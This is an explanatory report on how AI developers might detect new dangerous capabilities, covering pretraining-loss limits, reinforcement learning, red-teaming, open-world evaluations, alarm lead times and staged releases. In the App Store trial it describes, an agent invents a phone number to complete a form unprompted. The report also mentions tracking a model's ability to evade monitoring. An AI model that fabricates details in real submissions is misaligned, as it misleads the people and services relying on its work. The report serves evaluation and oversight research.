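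Like other forecasts that don't name a capability, the prediction is hard to score. Pachocki gives a range of loss but no test for what counts as transformative, and developers release new models so often that some impressive result will probably follow anyway. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledges part of the problem. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), one of the four weaknesses he identifies is that loss is detached from evaluations people can act on.

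### Abilities that appear after pretraining

Another weakness is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results such as correct answers or working code. Kaplan considers the loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but the loss doesn't depend on what the model learns afterward.

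Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, points out that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models.

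Researchers have tested most task-agnostic signals mainly on models learning to predict text or solve small puzzles. Developers could still measure hidden states or weights during reinforcement learning, but they would probably have to set new thresholds, because the data, the objective and the size of the updates all change. Howe's grokking alarm lost most of its warning time after much smaller changes to the training recipe.

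Tools and longer reasoning are a harder problem because they can add an ability without changing the weights. Giving a finished model access to a browser changes neither its learning coefficient nor its loss on a fixed text. In AISI's network simulations, models kept making progress as testers let them process more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. AISI expects a higher limit would have produced further gains. Monitoring every step of training would have shown no transition between the attempt that stopped halfway and the one that succeeded, because both used the same weights.

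Kaplan accepts loss as one measure and proposes tracking three others, according to 凤凰网科技: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover the later stages of training, but the last two are abilities specified in advance, and an overall score, like the average loss, can hide a change in a single skill.

### Looking without a list

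Open-ended red-teaming addresses unknown abilities more directly. Testers explore what a model can do and follow up anything unusual instead of working through a fixed set of questions. Automated versions can try far more inputs than people can, but many repeatedly rewrite prompts known to cause trouble. This helps to find new ways of triggering an old failure but is less likely to uncover a new ability. Yu and colleagues also cite research in which tests written by language models revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. They recommend bringing in outsiders and giving them a way to submit what they find, since people with different jobs and experience will try different things.

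Testers cannot easily tell when such a search has gone far enough. If they find nothing, the model may have no dangerous new ability, or they may not have tried the right kind of request. Planting abilities in a model and checking how many the team finds would give some idea of how much it misses.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving models a few long tasks in realistic conditions and studying closely what they do. People can step in if the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The aim is to find the most a model can do under good conditions, because a feat that is expensive and unreliable today may soon become common. Anthropic's documentation says Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", which makes evidence from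 open-world evaluations more important.

In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, prepared the privacy policy and forms, and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because the agent made a mistake, when it lost track of where its login details were.

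The record of the agent's actions also contained two things that the researchers had not set out to measure. When a form required a phone number, the agent invented one. While waiting for Apple, it changed how it checked the app's status, unprompted, and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed both. Recording the agent's actions therefore helps when nobody knows what to look for, but a person still has to read the record and notice the unexpected behavior.

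The evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues call an early warning system warn of the widespread use of an ability. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, which gave the company time to prepare for large numbers of apps submitted by AI agents. The trial gave no warning of abilities forming during training, because Opus 4.6 already had them when it was tested.

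One trial is also weak evidence that a model can't do something. If an agent succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten, a single trial will miss the ability 90% of the time. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The iPhone trial cost about $1,000, so 29 attempts at that price would cost about $29,000 for one task. Nearly all the money in that trial was spent on checking Apple's decision, so a better setup could cost much less, but expert time would still limit how many tasks a team could study.

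### What ten days would allow

Even a good alarm during training might leave little time to do any of this. Howe's alarm for induction went off about 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared. If the same ratio held in a large run and an ability appeared on day 60, the alarm would give 9.6 days of warning. Across the range of ratios Howe observed, it would give about 6 to 16 days. No one has shown that the ratio applies to large models or other abilities, so this is only an illustration.

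Suppose the developer needs one day to confirm that the alarm is real, three to find and describe the affected tokens, and four to write and check a test. That leaves less than two of the 9.6 days to run the test and decide what to do. The iPhone trial alone would have used up the whole period. Tools that translate internal activity into text might help the developer describe what is changing sooner, provided someone has a prompt that calls for the new ability.

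Howe's alarm was also built for a known ability, so a task-agnostic alarm with the same lead time would be much less useful. A regulator would have even less time, because the company that received the alarm would first have to decide to report it.

The developer could pause training to get more time, but the delays add up if most alarms are false. In the earlier example of a monitor with 500 false alarms and 20 real ones, pausing for a day at each alarm would add 520 days to the run. The developer could avoid this delay by saving a checkpoint and studying it while training continues.

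If a model can't do anything outside the training process, developers may need warning only before its first use, rather than before the ability appears. For example, if an ability appears on day 60 of a 90-day run and the developer then spends 30 days on safety tests, 60 days pass between the ability's arrival and the model's release. An alarm that sounds only when the ability appears could still be valuable. Developers have less time to respond if staff use unfinished models for their own work, or if the ability forms during reinforcement learning with access to real tools. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

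### Releasing in stages

Developers can gain more time after training by giving a model to a small group first. Project Glasswing let software companies use Mythos Preview to look for flaws and fix them before other people had access to a model of similar strength. The project also provided evidence that was unavailable from internal tests. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw.

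The first users can also discover abilities that the developer never tested for, but what they find depends on who they are. Security teams, for example, will mostly use a model to look for security flaws and would be unlikely to notice that it had also become unusually good at persuading people. To find unknown abilities, the first users would need to include people from many fields who are free to use the model for their own work, with enough safeguards to limit the harm if they find something dangerous.

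The time a developer gains this way also depends on its competitors. Epoch AI's estimates put Mythos Preview about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5 in hacking. If OpenAI had continued at the usual pace from there, the organisations in Project Glasswing would have had roughly four months before a rival model caught up. Both estimates are uncertain, so it could have been much less.
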